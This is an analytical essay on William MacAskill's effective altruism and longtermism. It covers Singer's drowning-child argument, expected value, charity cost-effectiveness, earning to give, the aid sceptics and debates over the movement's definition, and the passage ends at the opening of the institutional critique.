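# William MacAskill on effective altruism and longtermism: the arguments and their critics

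## Who MacAskill is and the ideas his work builds on

William MacAskill, born in 1987, is a Scottish moral philosopher who helped start effective altruism, which is both a project and the movement built around it. The project is to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good with given resources, and to act on the result. He is also the best-known defender of longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future should be among our main moral priorities today. Rich donors have acted on his ideas, including Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022.

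MacAskill grew up in Glasgow as William Crouch and took his present surname when he married in 2013. He studied philosophy at Cambridge, then did graduate work at Oxford. His doctoral thesis, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014), is about how to act when you do not know which moral theory is correct. After a junior research fellowship at Emmanuel College, Cambridge, he became an associate professor at Oxford in 2015, aged 28, and stayed until 2024. He is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, a research organisation he co-founded. His website gives his current subject as "AGI Preparedness", which means trying to work out where rapid change driven by AI, including artificial general intelligence (AGI), might lead and what people should do about it now. He is still interested in giving. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode from October,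 he and his colleague Mia Taylor discuss why wealthy donors should consider handing much of their philanthropy over to other people.

In *Want to Do More Good?*, Bajekal (2022) traces the organisations to a chance introduction. Soon after reaching Oxford, MacAskill met Toby Ord, an Australian philosopher who had pledged more than half of his future earnings to charity and wanted to find others who would do something similar. In 2009 the two launched Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge a tenth of their income. In 2011 MacAskill and Benjamin Todd founded 80,000 Hours, a careers advice service named after the length of an average working life. The Centre for Effective Altruism followed in 2012 as an umbrella body for both organisations. MacAskill also co-founded the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, where philosophers, economists and psychologists studied how to do the most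 good in impartial terms. MacAskill dates its founding to 2017, while the institute's own history gives 2018. It closed at the end of July 2025. MacAskill has therefore written most of his philosophy while promoting a movement with a stake in its conclusions, as his critics have noticed.

### The drowning child

The essay that set him on this path is older than he is. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, was writing at a time when poverty, a cyclone and civil war had made destitute refugees of at least nine million people from East Bengal, now Bangladesh. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million. The whole world had so far given about £65 million. Peter Singer, an Australian philosopher, argued that people in rich countries could not justify their response. In steps, the argument runs:

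1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving away money they would otherwise spend on things that matter much less.
4. So they ought to give that money away, and it is wrong not to.

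The argument depends on the second step, which Singer illustrates with a child drowning in a shallow pond. Almost everyone agrees that if you are walking past, you ought to wade in, because muddying your clothes is trivial beside a death. The principle makes no exception for how far away the child is or how many other people could help, so if it applies to the child in the pond, it also applies to people starving in Bengal.

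Singer sees no reason to think that people near us have a stronger claim to our help, though nearness may make us more likely to help them and may once have made our help more reliable. In 1000-Word Philosophy's *Ethics and Absolute Poverty*, Boesch (2021) tests whether distance matters by imagining a button in the pond that saves a toddler in another country. If you would still ruin your clothes to press it, distance did not matter to your decision.

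Singer rejects the argument that I need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everybody in my position gave that much. He says this conclusion holds only if everybody else does give £5. They don't, so a larger gift from me will prevent suffering that a £5 gift would not.

Singer gives two versions of the principle, which differ in how much they require us to give. The strong version, stated above, is the one he thinks correct. It requires us to give until giving more would cause us and our dependents as much suffering as it relieved, which means living not far above the level of a refugee. The moderate version requires us to prevent something very bad only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks even this version would make it wrong to buy new clothes just to look well dressed, and would make giving to famine relief a duty rather than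 charity, which is admirable but optional.

Singer counts doing something "wrong in itself" among the sacrifices that can excuse us from helping, so his principle does not permit anyone to steal for the hungry. Although he inclines towards utilitarianism, he says in a later postscript that he meant the argument for anyone who accepts its premises, and so let readers supply their own account of what is morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur pointed out a weakness in this approach, which is that a person could hold, without obvious irrationality, that dressing fashionably is morally significant. Singer concedes the point and concludes that the moderate version of his principle demands too little of people.

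Most readers have balked at how much they would have to give. Singer replies that a demanding conclusion may show a fault in our ordinary standards and not in the argument. That is partly fair, but the argument itself rests on an ordinary judgement about the pond, and a critic can ask why we should keep that judgement but give up our equally firm belief that we may sometimes buy a new coat. The pond also involves a single rescue, whereas a donor can repeat the rescue until the money runs out. Boesch's button does not address this difference. Arthur thought we may give our interests extra weight because they are ours; Singer answers that some impartiality is part of what makes a judgement moral. Much of the later quarrel over effective altruism comes back to this disagreement. Neri raises a political complaint in *Death in a Shallow Pond by David Edmonds*, a hostile 2026 review of a book about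 the thought experiment, asking what put so many children in the water in the first place. Singer had at least a partial answer in 1972, since he wanted campaigns for government aid as well as private gifts.

For decades, teachers asked students to find the mistake in Peter Singer's essay "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". MacAskill read it at eighteen and could not find one, according to Gideon Lewis-Kraus's *New Yorker* profile, *The Reluctant Prophet of Effective Altruism* (2022). As a graduate student, he would order a glass of water at the pub and refill it from a can of cheap lager he had bought round the corner. By 2022, Bajekal reports, he was living on £26,000 a year and giving away the rest of his income.

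He asked much less of other people. Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer* credits Singer's essay with inspiring the organisation's two founders, but its pledge is for ten per cent, far less than Singer's strong principle demands. The organisation now counts 11,189 people who have taken the pledge, up from a little over 7,000 when Bajekal wrote. MacAskill's more distinctive step was to take up a point Singer had mentioned only in passing, that aid should be of whatever type works best, and ask which gift does the most good once someone has decided to give.

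### Consequentialism and its rivals

The phrase "the most good" sounds like consequentialism, the view that one ought always to promote overall value, so what ultimately matters about an action is how good its results are. Utilitarianism is the most famous form of consequentialism. The textbook *An Introduction to Utilitarianism* (Chappell, Meissner and MacAskill, 2024) defines it by adding three claims: the value of an outcome depends only on the well-being of the individuals in it, a given amount of well-being counts equally no matter whose it is, and we can add up the well-being of different individuals to find the value of the whole.

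Non-consequentialists agree that results matter but think other things matter too. Deontologists believe morality includes rules or duties that bind us even when breaking them would do more good. Philosophers call such a rule a side constraint when it limits what we may do even for a good end. Virtue ethicists start instead from what a person of good character would be like.

Consequentialists and deontologists can disagree about when to keep a promise. Suppose a dying friend hands you £10,000 and you promise to pass it to his nephew. Nobody else knows, the nephew is comfortably off, and a charity could save two children with the money. A consequentialist will weigh the children's lives against the nephew's loss, the risk that somebody finds out and the harm to your own habits of honesty, and will conclude that you should break your promise if the children's lives matter more. A deontologist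 can answer that you have no right to give the money to the charity because it was never yours.

They can also disagree about whether small benefits to many people can add up to outweigh a large benefit to one. Most of us would save one person's life rather than cure a hundred strangers of a mild headache. Utilitarians would too but, as the chapter *Types of Utilitarianism* explains, they hold that some number of headaches, perhaps an extremely high one, would outweigh the life. Opponents of aggregation deny that any number would. The dispute becomes practical when the many people are the population of the future.

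In daily life the gap is narrower than these cases suggest. Nearly all utilitarians distinguish what makes an action right from how a person should decide what to do. They advise us to almost always keep promises, tell the truth and obey the law, because people who calculate consequences case by case make mistakes.

MacAskill does not call himself a utilitarian. In Conversations with Tyler's *William MacAskill on Effective Altruism, Moral Progress, and Cultural Innovation*, he told the economist Tyler Cowen that utilitarianism is the view he is most inclined to argue for in seminar rooms, because he thinks academics underrate it. He added that we should have some degree of belief in several moral views and look for a compromise between them. Refuting utilitarianism therefore does not necessarily refute MacAskill's position. But he relies heavily on impartiality and on adding up benefits,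 so objections to either usually apply to his arguments.

### Expected value and counterfactual impact

Donors rarely know what their money will achieve, so comparing gifts requires a way to rank uncertain options. MacAskill usually ranks them by expected value, which is the sum of the values of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. *Types of Utilitarianism* gives the example of choosing between a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives and a 50 per cent chance of saving 150.

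- 0.10 × 1,000 = 100 expected lives
- 0.50 × 150 = 75 expected lives

The long shot has the higher expected value, even though nine times out of ten it saves nobody. Someone who faced many separate choices like this would very probably save more people by taking the long shot each time, but a choice made only once needs a different justification. The same arithmetic can also favor ever smaller chances of ever larger benefits. A one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives is worth 1,000 expected lives, ten times as many as the long shot. Several of the arguments for longtermism rely on small chances of very large benefits in this way.

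Expected value also separates good decisions from lucky ones. In an example from the same chapter, a doctor treats a patient's chronic runny nose with a drug that cures one patient in a hundred and kills the rest. The patient happens to be cured, but the doctor was still reckless to prescribe the drug.

Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened anyway. Suppose you give £1,000 to a charity, which buys 200 mosquito nets at £5 each. If you hadn't, another donor would have given £750, enough for 150 nets. Your gift has added 50 nets, not 200. But the other donor still has her £750. If she gives it to an equally good charity instead of spending it on herself, your gift will have done the full £1,000 worth of good.

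In practice you would not know whether she would step in, so you would combine the two ideas. If there was a 60 per cent chance that she would, and she puts whatever she saves towards the sofa, your expected counterfactual impact is 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 200, or 110 nets. Singer already used half of this reasoning in his reply about the £5 gift, where he said that what I ought to give depends on what other people are going to do.

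### Forerunners and main works

Longtermism had a history before MacAskill wrote about it. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued that a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 per cent of us, because it would cut off humanity's future. Nick Bostrom established the study of existential risk, the risk of human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which closed in April 2024, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral thesis that the far future is overwhelmingly important, and Ord introduced the subject to general readers in *The Precipice* (2020).

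MacAskill's own main works, in order, are these. The dates of the recent essays come from his staff page, Forethought's *William MacAskill*.

- 2015: *Doing Good Better*, a popular book on choosing charities and careers by their results.
- 2019: "The Definition of Effective Altruism", a paper on what the movement does and does not claim.
- 2020: *Moral Uncertainty*, with Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord, which grew out of the subject of his thesis.
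- 2019, 2021 and 2025: "The Case for Strong Longtermism", with the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. It began as a working paper, went through a revision, and came out in the volume *Essays on Longtermism*.
- 2022: "Are We Living at the Hinge of History?", on whether our own time is unusually influential. It appeared in a volume on Parfit's legacy.
- 2022: *What We Owe the Future*, his case for longtermism to the general public.
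- 2025: *Better Futures*, a series of essays, some with co-authors, on making the future much better in the cases where humanity survives.
- 2026: further essays for Forethought, including "Viatopia", "The Saturation View", a group on how countries might build advanced AI together, and one that takes aim at Bostrom. Bostrom's "Maxipok" rule tells us to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe; MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond existential risk*, reply that we can also shape the long-term future through the values, institutions and distributions of power that become locked in.

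## Doing Good Better: choosing charities and careers by results

MacAskill begins *Doing Good Better* (2015) with the story of the PlayPump, a playground roundabout that draws water from underground as children spin it. Trevor Field, a South African advertising man, saw one in 1989 and bought the patent. Over the next two decades, the PlayPump won a World Bank award, praise from Bill Clinton and a $16.4 million grant from Laura Bush, then First Lady. By 2009 Field's charity had installed 1,800 of the pumps in four African countries.

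The PlayPump was worse than the hand pump it replaced. An ordinary roundabout spins freely, but one that lifts water needs constant pushing, so the children got tired and the village women ended up doing it. A PlayPump cost $14,000, four times as much as a hand pump, and supplied a fifth of the hand pump's 1,300 litres an hour. One reporter estimated that the roundabout would have to turn for 27 hours a day to supply a typical village. MacAskill stands by the story but corrects one point in his *Errata for Doing Good Better*. One of the two damning reports carried UNICEF's logo, but UNICEF had released it by mistake and never approved it.

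MacAskill blames ineffective giving on donors' lack of feedback. A shopper who buys a silk shirt that turns out to be polyester soon notices, but a donor who pays for a useless pump on another continent probably never hears about it. MacAskill therefore wants donors to ask five questions before they give.

### The five questions

1. *How many people benefit, and by how much?* The example is James Orbinski, who ran a small Red Cross hospital in Kigali during the Rwandan genocide of 1994 and had to decide whom to treat.
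2. *Is this the most effective thing you can do?* Free school uniforms get children into school. Treating them for intestinal worms, by the book's figures, gets fifteen times as many extra years of schooling for the same money.
3. *Is this area neglected?* An earthquake brings in donations because it is news, while malaria kills every day and isn't. MacAskill put malaria's share of the world's death and ill health at 3.3 per cent and spending on it at $1.6 billion a year. His errata give later figures of 1.8 per cent and $2.7 billion, so the gap has narrowed.
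4. *What would have happened otherwise?* D. A. Henderson led the campaign that eradicated smallpox and collected the medals. But if he had turned the job down, somebody else would have done it. MacAskill gives the credit to Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister who persuaded the World Health Assembly to attempt eradication in 1958, when nobody had ever eradicated a disease.
5. *What are the chances of success, and how good would success be?* The example is voting. Suppose your vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding an election, and the better party would be worth $100 billion to the country. The expected value of voting is then $10,000, although you will almost certainly change nothing.

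The smallpox example came from Irlam's *In praise of Viktor Zhdanov* (2011), which MacAskill later admitted he should have cited. The example also shows how hard the fourth question is to answer. If Zhdanov had kept quiet in 1958, another delegate might have made the same proposal a few years later. In that case, Zhdanov saved only the people who would have died because of the delay, which is still a great many lives, though nobody can say how many.

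### Putting a number on health

To compare a charity that treats AIDS with one that prevents blindness, you need a common unit. MacAskill uses the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), from health economics. One QALY is a year of life in full health, and a year in worse health counts as a fraction of one. Amia Srinivasan's review in the London Review of Books, *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, gives some of the book's weights: 0.5 for a year with untreated AIDS, 0.9 for a year with treated AIDS, and 0.4 for a year of blindness.

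Suppose two charities each want $10,000 from you. The other numbers here are invented.

- The first buys AIDS drugs for a patient who would otherwise live five more years at 0.5 and will now live ten at 0.9. The gain is (10 × 0.9) − (5 × 0.5) = 6.5 QALYs.
- The second pays for an operation that saves the sight of someone with thirty years left to live. The gain is 30 × (1 − 0.4) = 18 QALYs.

The operation produces a much larger gain. But if a year of blindness counted as 0.8, the operation's gain would be 30 × 0.2 = 6 QALYs, slightly less than the gain from the AIDS drugs. The ranking can therefore depend on a weight that reasonable people dispute.

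MacAskill would reply that the important comparisons are not close. He estimates that $1,000 spent on insecticide-treated bed nets through the Against Malaria Foundation buys about 10 QALYs, while the same money spent treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with AIDS, buys 0.02. No disagreement over weights will eliminate that 500-fold difference. He says it would still be vital to pick the best programmes even if the top estimate were fifty times too high.

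Alexey Guzey, the book's most persistent critic, thinks this is too optimistic. In *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments*, he points out that GiveWell, a research group that looks for the most cost-effective charities, found in 2011 that a widely used estimate for deworming was wrong by a factor of about 100. He adds that GiveWell warned readers on its own page about bed nets not to take such estimates literally. The charge of misrepresentation looks weak, because GiveWell told Guzey it was happy with how MacAskill had presented its work, and the figure for nets was GiveWell's own, not the discredited deworming estimate. The statistical objection is stronger, because the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be too high.

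Guzey has a stronger case on deworming, the book's example of a dull programme that works. The economist Michael Kremer tested ways of improving Kenyan schools by trying each one in some schools and not others. Extra textbooks did not raise most children's test scores. Deworming cut absence by a quarter, and MacAskill wrote that it "worked incredibly well". Guzey noticed that Kremer's study found no improvement in test scores from deworming either, which the book leaves out.

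MacAskill answered that textbooks can only help children by teaching them something, whereas deworming might also improve their health or later earnings. That is fair, but the earnings evidence is weaker than he suggested. He had written that dewormed children went on to earn 20 per cent more, and later conceded that this held only for those in waged work. Guzey quotes the follow-up study's result for the full sample, in which non-farm earnings were 15 per cent higher but the difference was not statistically significant. In his errata, MacAskill now argues that a 50-cent pill is worth buying if it gives a child a decent chance of earning much more. I think this is a good argument, though more modest than the book's.

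### The hundredfold multiplier

MacAskill's argument for giving abroad starts from the difference in incomes. When he was writing, a typical American worker earned $28,000 a year and a very poor Indian farmer about $220, after adjusting for what money buys in each country. Surveys suggest that each doubling of income raises people's life satisfaction by about the same amount. *Subjective well-being and income* (Stevenson and Wolfers, 2013) found this pattern in both rich and poor countries, with no income at which it stopped. So another $220 should do as much for the farmer as another $28,000 would do for the American. The second sum is about 127 times the first, which MacAskill rounds down and calls the "100x Multiplier".

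If well-being is a + b × log(income), an extra dollar adds b ÷ income, so it does 127 times as much for the farmer, whose income is 127 times smaller. This holds only for small sums. Giving one farmer the whole $28,000 would double his income about seven times, while sharing it among 127 farmers would double each one's income once.

The result depends heavily on how fast the value of money falls as people get richer. The multiplier would be about 1,430 if a dollar's value fell with income to the power of 1.5, but only 11 if it fell with the square root of income. MacAskill says mainstream economists use the logarithmic curve or one on which the value falls faster, so he regards a multiplier of 100 as cautious.

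Guzey objects that the surveys show only a correlation. An Effective Altruism Forum post, *Money barely increases happiness*, suggests two ways the correlation might mislead: hard-working people may be both happier and richer, and some of the pleasure of a high income may come from out-earning the neighbours. These are good reasons to doubt that money does as much for anyone as the surveys imply, but they affect the multiplier less, because b cancels out. If income matters half as much for everybody as the surveys imply, the farmer gains half as much, the American loses half as much, and the ratio stays at 127. To lower the ratio, a critic has to show that the surveys exaggerate the effect of income more for the poor than for the rich.

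### Doctors, bankers and replaceability

MacAskill applies the same reasoning to jobs. His example is Gregory Lewis, a doctor who wanted to know how many lives he would save. Dividing the total benefit of British medicine by the number of doctors gives about 70 lives per career, according to 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)*. But Britain already has plenty of doctors, and they treat the most urgent cases whether or not another joins them. The relevant figure is the difference an extra doctor makes, which is much smaller. 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 3)* estimates that a typical forty-year medical career does roughly as much good as giving $20,000 to one of GiveWell's top charities.

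A doctor can give away far more than that, which is the case for earning to give: taking a well-paid job in order to donate much of the income. MacAskill had already defended the idea in a philosophy journal, in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). Sophie, a graduate, can work for a charity on $50,000 a year, or earn $150,000 elsewhere and give away $100,000. He thinks she does more good by giving, for four reasons:

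- Her donations pay for two charity workers, where she would have been one.
- She can send the money to the best charity she can find, but may not be able to get a job there.
- If she changes her mind about what matters most, she can redirect her donations more easily than her career.
- Somebody else would have done the charity job nearly as well, but whoever took the lucrative job in her place would probably have given little away.

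He then multiplies three factors. There are two workers, each is at a charity ten times as cost-effective, and half of Sophie's own work would have happened anyway, so the difference made is 2 × 10 × 2 = 40 times as large. But if Sophie can get a job at the best charity, the ten becomes one, and if the charity would struggle to replace her, the last two shrinks towards one. If both are true, a factor of about two remains, which an unusual talent for the work could easily outweigh.

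MacAskill also argued that donating from a morally controversial job is often better than donating from a harmless one that pays less. In his example, if Sophie refuses to work as an engineer for an oil company, another engineer will take the job and the company will emit just as much carbon. He ruled out "reprehensible" work such as drug dealing. Critics doubted that he had drawn the line in the right place. A post on Oxford's Practical Ethics blog quotes a Wall Street veteran who thought that the people who packaged mortgages into securities could not undo the harm even with everything they had ever earned.

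80,000 Hours backed away from much of this in the same month the book came out. Its post *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) rejects the excuse that somebody else would do a harmful job anyway. It argues that half of a large harm is still a large harm, and that it is wrong to shoot a man even if a hitman is about to. The post adds that charities often find it hard to hire, and that the runner-up for a job does something else useful. It ends by apologising to readers whom the earlier advice may have discouraged from working for good organisations.

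80,000 Hours continued to recommend earning to give, but only for some people. It kept the points about flexibility and added that some people are unusually good at making money and should specialise in it. In 2013, MacAskill had made the broader claim that giving from a harmless, well-paid job was typically better than charity work.

### Sweatshops and Fairtrade

MacAskill also tells shoppers not to boycott sweatshops. He said in the Christian Science Monitor's *Forget 'Fairtrade'* that the jobs are horrible but the alternatives are worse: scavenging on dumps, prostitution, and back-breaking farm work. He added that South Korea and Taiwan had grown rich by selling cheap goods.

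Blattman and Dercon (2018), in *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health*, tested part of this directly. They persuaded five Ethiopian firms to hire at random from among 947 applicants. One group got a factory job offer, a second got $300 and some business training, and a third got neither. After a year, the job offer had made no difference to employment or income, mostly because people quit within months, while the $300 and training had raised earnings by 33 per cent. An earlier version of the paper, *Occupational Choice in Early Industrializing Societies* (2016), reports that each month of factory work raised the rate of serious health problems by one percentage point.

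This counts against the idea that a sweatshop job is a prize, but it doesn't show that boycotts help. As Blattman explains, applicants used the factories as a kind of safety net while they looked for something better, and closing the factory would take that away. A trial of individual job offers also can't show whether factories make a whole country richer over thirty years, which was MacAskill's point about East Asia. The success of the $300 grants fits his advice to buy the cheap shirt and give the savings to the poor. But the 2018 results cover only one year, which is too short to show whether the new businesses lasted.

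He argues against Fairtrade in a similar way. Marotta on Money's *A Review of Fair Trade Efforts and Sweatshops* quotes his conclusion that buying Fairtrade gives "very small amounts of money to people in comparatively well-off countries". *Fair Trade*, a philosophical defence of the practice, replies that there is a lot of evidence that the programmes benefit poor farmers, for example through better access to training and credit.

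Both can be right, because MacAskill is comparing Fairtrade with a donation. If a shopper pays an extra dollar for coffee and 20 cents of it reaches a grower who earns $2,000 a year, the logarithmic curve implies that the extra dollar does about a forty-fifth as much good as a dollar given to the $220 farmer. These figures are made up, but they would have to change a lot for Fairtrade to do more good than the donation. A better defense of Fairtrade is that most shoppers never donate what they save.

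The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises a different objection in *Effective Altruistism and ethical consumerism*, noting that MacAskill refuses to apply this reasoning to meat. MacAskill says it would be wrong to eat factory-farmed meat and offset it with a donation to an animal charity, even if animals suffered less overall. But then he needs to explain why we may buy the sweatshop shirt and offset it with bed nets. One possible answer is that buying the shirt benefits the worker who made it, while buying meat doesn't benefit the pig. That answer works only if the factory job is better than the worker's alternatives, which the Ethiopian trial puts in doubt.

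### What it costs to save a life

*Doing Good Better* puts the cost of saving a life at $3,400, the price of 560 bed nets. Fundraisers used to claim it cost far less, and GiveWell (2017) quotes one charity's promise that a $10 net saves a life. Most children who sleep under a net would have survived without it, so preventing one death takes hundreds of nets.

GiveWell's range is now $3,500 to $5,500, according to *Want to help save the most lives possible?*, a recent guide for donors. The earlier estimate of $3,400 has held up well. American prices have risen by more than a third since 2015, so $3,400 then is worth around $4,600 today, near the middle of the range.

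Donors' actual results are harder to determine. Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) reports that the grantmaker had committed more than $1 billion on GiveWell's advice and believes these grants have saved over 100,000 lives. That is about $10,000 a life, well above the quoted cost of $3,400. The two figures need not conflict, because some of the money may have gone to programmes that raise incomes or improve health without preventing many deaths. Even so, the results of a large programme are unlikely to match a single cost-per-life figure neatly.

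### The aid sceptics

All these sums depend on the assumption that aid has no serious side effects. Angus Deaton, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2015, doubts this. In a Boston Review forum that year, and in his book *The Great Escape*, he argued that outside money can damage the politics of poor countries. A government that depends on taxpayers has to keep them reasonably content, while one that is funded by aid, or lets foreign charities run its clinics, can ignore them. The philosopher Larry Temkin took up this worry in lectures at Oxford in 2017 and later in *Being Good in a World of Need*. He added that charities may lure skilled workers away from local institutions, and that donors might collectively do harm even if each does what is best.

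MacAskill's *Aid Scepticism and Effective Altruism* (2019) is a sharp reply. He counts more than 150 uses of words like "may" and "might" in Temkin's article and quotes Temkin's own admission that he has offered no empirical evidence. Almost anything might do harm, MacAskill says, including buying goods that poor countries make. He then separates the charities he recommends from the aid that Deaton attacks:

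- The sceptics mostly write about money that passes between governments, whereas individuals give to charities.
- They mostly write about attempts to produce economic growth, where the record is unclear. Health has a much better record, and Deaton himself credits health campaigns with saving millions of lives.
- They write about typical aid, and a donor needs to know only about the best. You wouldn't judge one herbal remedy by how well herbal remedies work in general.

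He concedes that nets probably contribute to insecticide resistance in mosquitoes, and that free nets might undercut local sellers. But GiveWell has looked into these problems, and in surveys more than 80 per cent of the nets were still hanging six months after delivery.

MacAskill answers Temkin's point about donors acting together by arguing that if one gift does more good than harm, a million gifts will too. He admits this could fail if the harms grow faster than the benefits as gifts increase, but sees no reason to think they do. Deaton's argument gives a possible reason. One donor's nets will not free a health minister from responsibility for health care, but a foreign-run health system might. The bed net trials could not detect this effect, because they compare villages under the same government. MacAskill is right that Temkin has not shown any harm, but the evidence that nets prevent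 malaria does not rule out the harm Deaton describes.

Recent cuts to aid bear on the dispute. *Want to help save the most lives possible?* cites a tracker that attributes roughly 600,000 deaths to the collapse of USAID, the American aid agency. If aid had merely replaced what governments would otherwise do, those governments should have stepped in when it ended, and these figures suggest many have not. But the death toll is an estimate, and a government that loses its aid overnight has no time to build a replacement.

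MacAskill's last argument is that Singer's case does not depend on aid. It is about whether we may spend money on luxuries when we could prevent something terrible, and there are many terrible things to prevent. By his estimate, $10,000 could spare 1.2 million hens from battery cages, or spare people a total of twenty years of needless imprisonment. This supports the duty to give but not the hundredfold multiplier, which is a claim about what money does for the very poor and would have to be lowered if Deaton were right.

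## What effective altruism claims, and whether it neglects politics

*Doing Good Better* gave donors five questions to ask but no exact account of what effective altruism is. Seventeen people had picked the name by a vote in December 2011, while founding the Centre for Effective Altruism, and they left it undefined. MacAskill (2019), in *The Definition of Effective Altruism*, tried to settle the matter. On his definition, effective altruism is:

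1. using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of resources, where "the good" tentatively means well-being, counted impartially; and
2. using the results to try to improve the world.

The first part describes a field of research and the second a social movement. MacAskill compares writing the definition to engineering. He wanted a concept that matched what people in the movement already did, and that would improve the world if many others adopted it.

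### What the terms mean

The definition is *maximising* in a narrow sense. It covers getting more good out of what you give, but not giving more. A lawyer who gives away £50 a year and takes great care over where it goes meets the definition.

*Impartial* and *welfarist* together mean that how good a world is depends only on the levels of well-being in it, not on who has them. If Ann's well-being is 8 and Ben's is 3, a world where Ann has 3 and Ben has 8 would be exactly as good, even if Ann is British and Ben is Kenyan, or one of the two worlds contains finer paintings. The rule doesn't settle whether 5 each would be better than 8 and 3, so egalitarians can accept it as easily as utilitarians. It also doesn't compare worlds with different numbers of people.

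MacAskill needed some limit on what counts as good, because otherwise a white supremacist who efficiently pursued his own idea of the good would be an effective altruist. Choosing a single moral theory would have shut out much of the movement. *Tentatively* means that the focus on well-being is a working assumption, which the movement could drop if it became convinced that something else mattered more.

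The last term, *non-normative*, has caused the most trouble. It means that the definition describes a project and makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. MacAskill reports a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders in which 80 per cent opposed including a duty of sacrifice in the definition and 12.5 per cent supported it. Seventy per cent favoured leaving out moral claims altogether, and 20 per cent were against. Fewer supported impartial welfarism, with 52.5 per cent in favour and 25 per cent against.

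In a 2017 survey of 1,843 ordinary members, however, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a duty than as an opportunity. MacAskill left duty out of his definition partly so that people with many different moral views could join. He adds that Giving What We Can had tried appealing to both duty and opportunity, and found that opportunity recruited far better. That finding supports leaving duty out of a leaflet more than out of a definition, and it has encouraged the suspicion that the definition is deliberately vague.

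### Is it utilitarianism?

MacAskill points to three differences between effective altruism and utilitarianism, which many critics treat as the same thing. Effective altruism demands no sacrifice, whereas utilitarians think you must give up your own interests whenever others would gain more. Effective altruists can respect side constraints, while utilitarians accept any means to the best result. The definition of effective altruism also leaves open whether the good is the sum of well-being, as utilitarians hold.

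MacAskill's two-part definition does not mention side constraints. He adds them in passing when he applies it, and he cites a strong norm in the movement against "ends justify the means" reasoning. But the definition itself allows effective altruists to respect side constraints without requiring them to. A woman who carefully researched bed nets and then stole from her neighbour to buy them would satisfy both parts.

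The critics also have some reason for their mistake. In the 2017 survey, 52.8 per cent of members leaned towards utilitarianism and 3.9 per cent towards deontology. In *Effective Altruism and Its Critics* (2017), Gabriel distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism, which fits most moral theories, from a thick version, which is broadly utilitarian. He directs his objections at the thick version. Brian Berkey, a philosopher at the University of Pennsylvania, replies in *The Philosophical Core of Effective Altruism* (2020) that only the thin version is effective altruism. Many people who accept it also happen to be utilitarians.

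### Is it too thin to disagree with?

In a review for the London Review of Books, Srinivasan presents MacAskill with a dilemma. If effective altruists think we must do the most good possible, they are asking most people to overhaul their lives. If they only want us to try to make things better, every decent person already agrees with them.

Many decent people give to charity, and few ask which gift would do the most good. A project built around that question is neither trivial nor ruinously demanding. But a project, like chemistry, can't be false, so a critic can only decline to take part.

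That would be fine if effective altruists never criticised people who decline, but they do. MacAskill once visited a hospital in Addis Ababa for women with fistulas, a childbirth injury, and was moved by the patients he met. He still decided not to give to the charity that supports it because, in words Srinivasan quotes, doing so would be "unfair to those I could have helped more". Calling something unfair is a moral criticism, and nothing in the definition supports it. Some people in the movement are uneasy too. *Clarifying the core of effective altruism*, a post on the movement's own forum, calls it odd to leave morality out of the definition when a shared belief in its importance is one of the things that distinguish effective altruists.

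One way to restore some moral obligation is a conditional duty: you needn't give, but if you do, you should give where it does the most good. The philosopher Theron Pummer defends a cautious version, on which it is wrong to choose a much worse option when the better one would require no greater sacrifice. Berkey thinks this rules out too little. If my attachment to golf makes it a sacrifice to give away money I could spend improving my game, then my attachment to the local opera house makes it a sacrifice to send that money to a malaria charity instead. Pummer's principle therefore allows me to fund the opera. It applies only to donors who don't care which charity they support, such as someone who gives because of a good television advert. Many people give like that, but effective altruists also want the opera lover to switch to a charity that does more good.

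Berkey concludes that effective altruists must believe in an unconditional duty to help, though they can disagree about its size. Without such a duty, they couldn't criticise a rich man who gives nothing. He also finds it hard to imagine anyone joining the civil rights movement while thinking its values optional. He is probably right about effective altruism's arguments, though MacAskill could reply that a definition of membership need not include every belief that members use to persuade each other.

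MacAskill does hold such a belief. In *Giving isn't demanding* (2018), he, Andreas Mogensen and Toby Ord defend the "very weak principle of sacrifice", which holds that most middle-class people in rich countries ought to use at least 10 per cent of their income to improve other people's lives effectively. Singer's critics complain that he asks for almost everything. The three philosophers reply that this complaint has no force against their principle, because a tenth is so little.

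It is hard to call it too demanding to ask someone who earns $50,000 a year to give away $5,000 of it. On the logarithmic curve behind the hundredfold multiplier, the well-being she loses is about 15 per cent of what she would gain if her income doubled. By recent estimates, her gift saves roughly one life a year.

Unlike the definition, this principle is a claim that people can reject. A libertarian may deny that we owe strangers anything, and an opera lover may deny that she has to give *effectively*. The principle is also harder to limit than it looks. If saving one life is worth $5,000 of her money, saving the next seems worth another $5,000, and Singer's argument applies again. The words "at least" let the authors avoid saying where the obligation ends.

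### The institutional critique

The most common objection to effective altruism is that it treats the symptoms of poverty, for example by buying bed nets, and leaves the political causes alone. Srinivasan notes that the word "oppression" appears once in *Doing Good Better*, and that MacAskill doesn't discuss debt, trade, war or the exploitation of labour as sources of misery. She thinks he takes the world as fixed and asks only what one more person should do in it.

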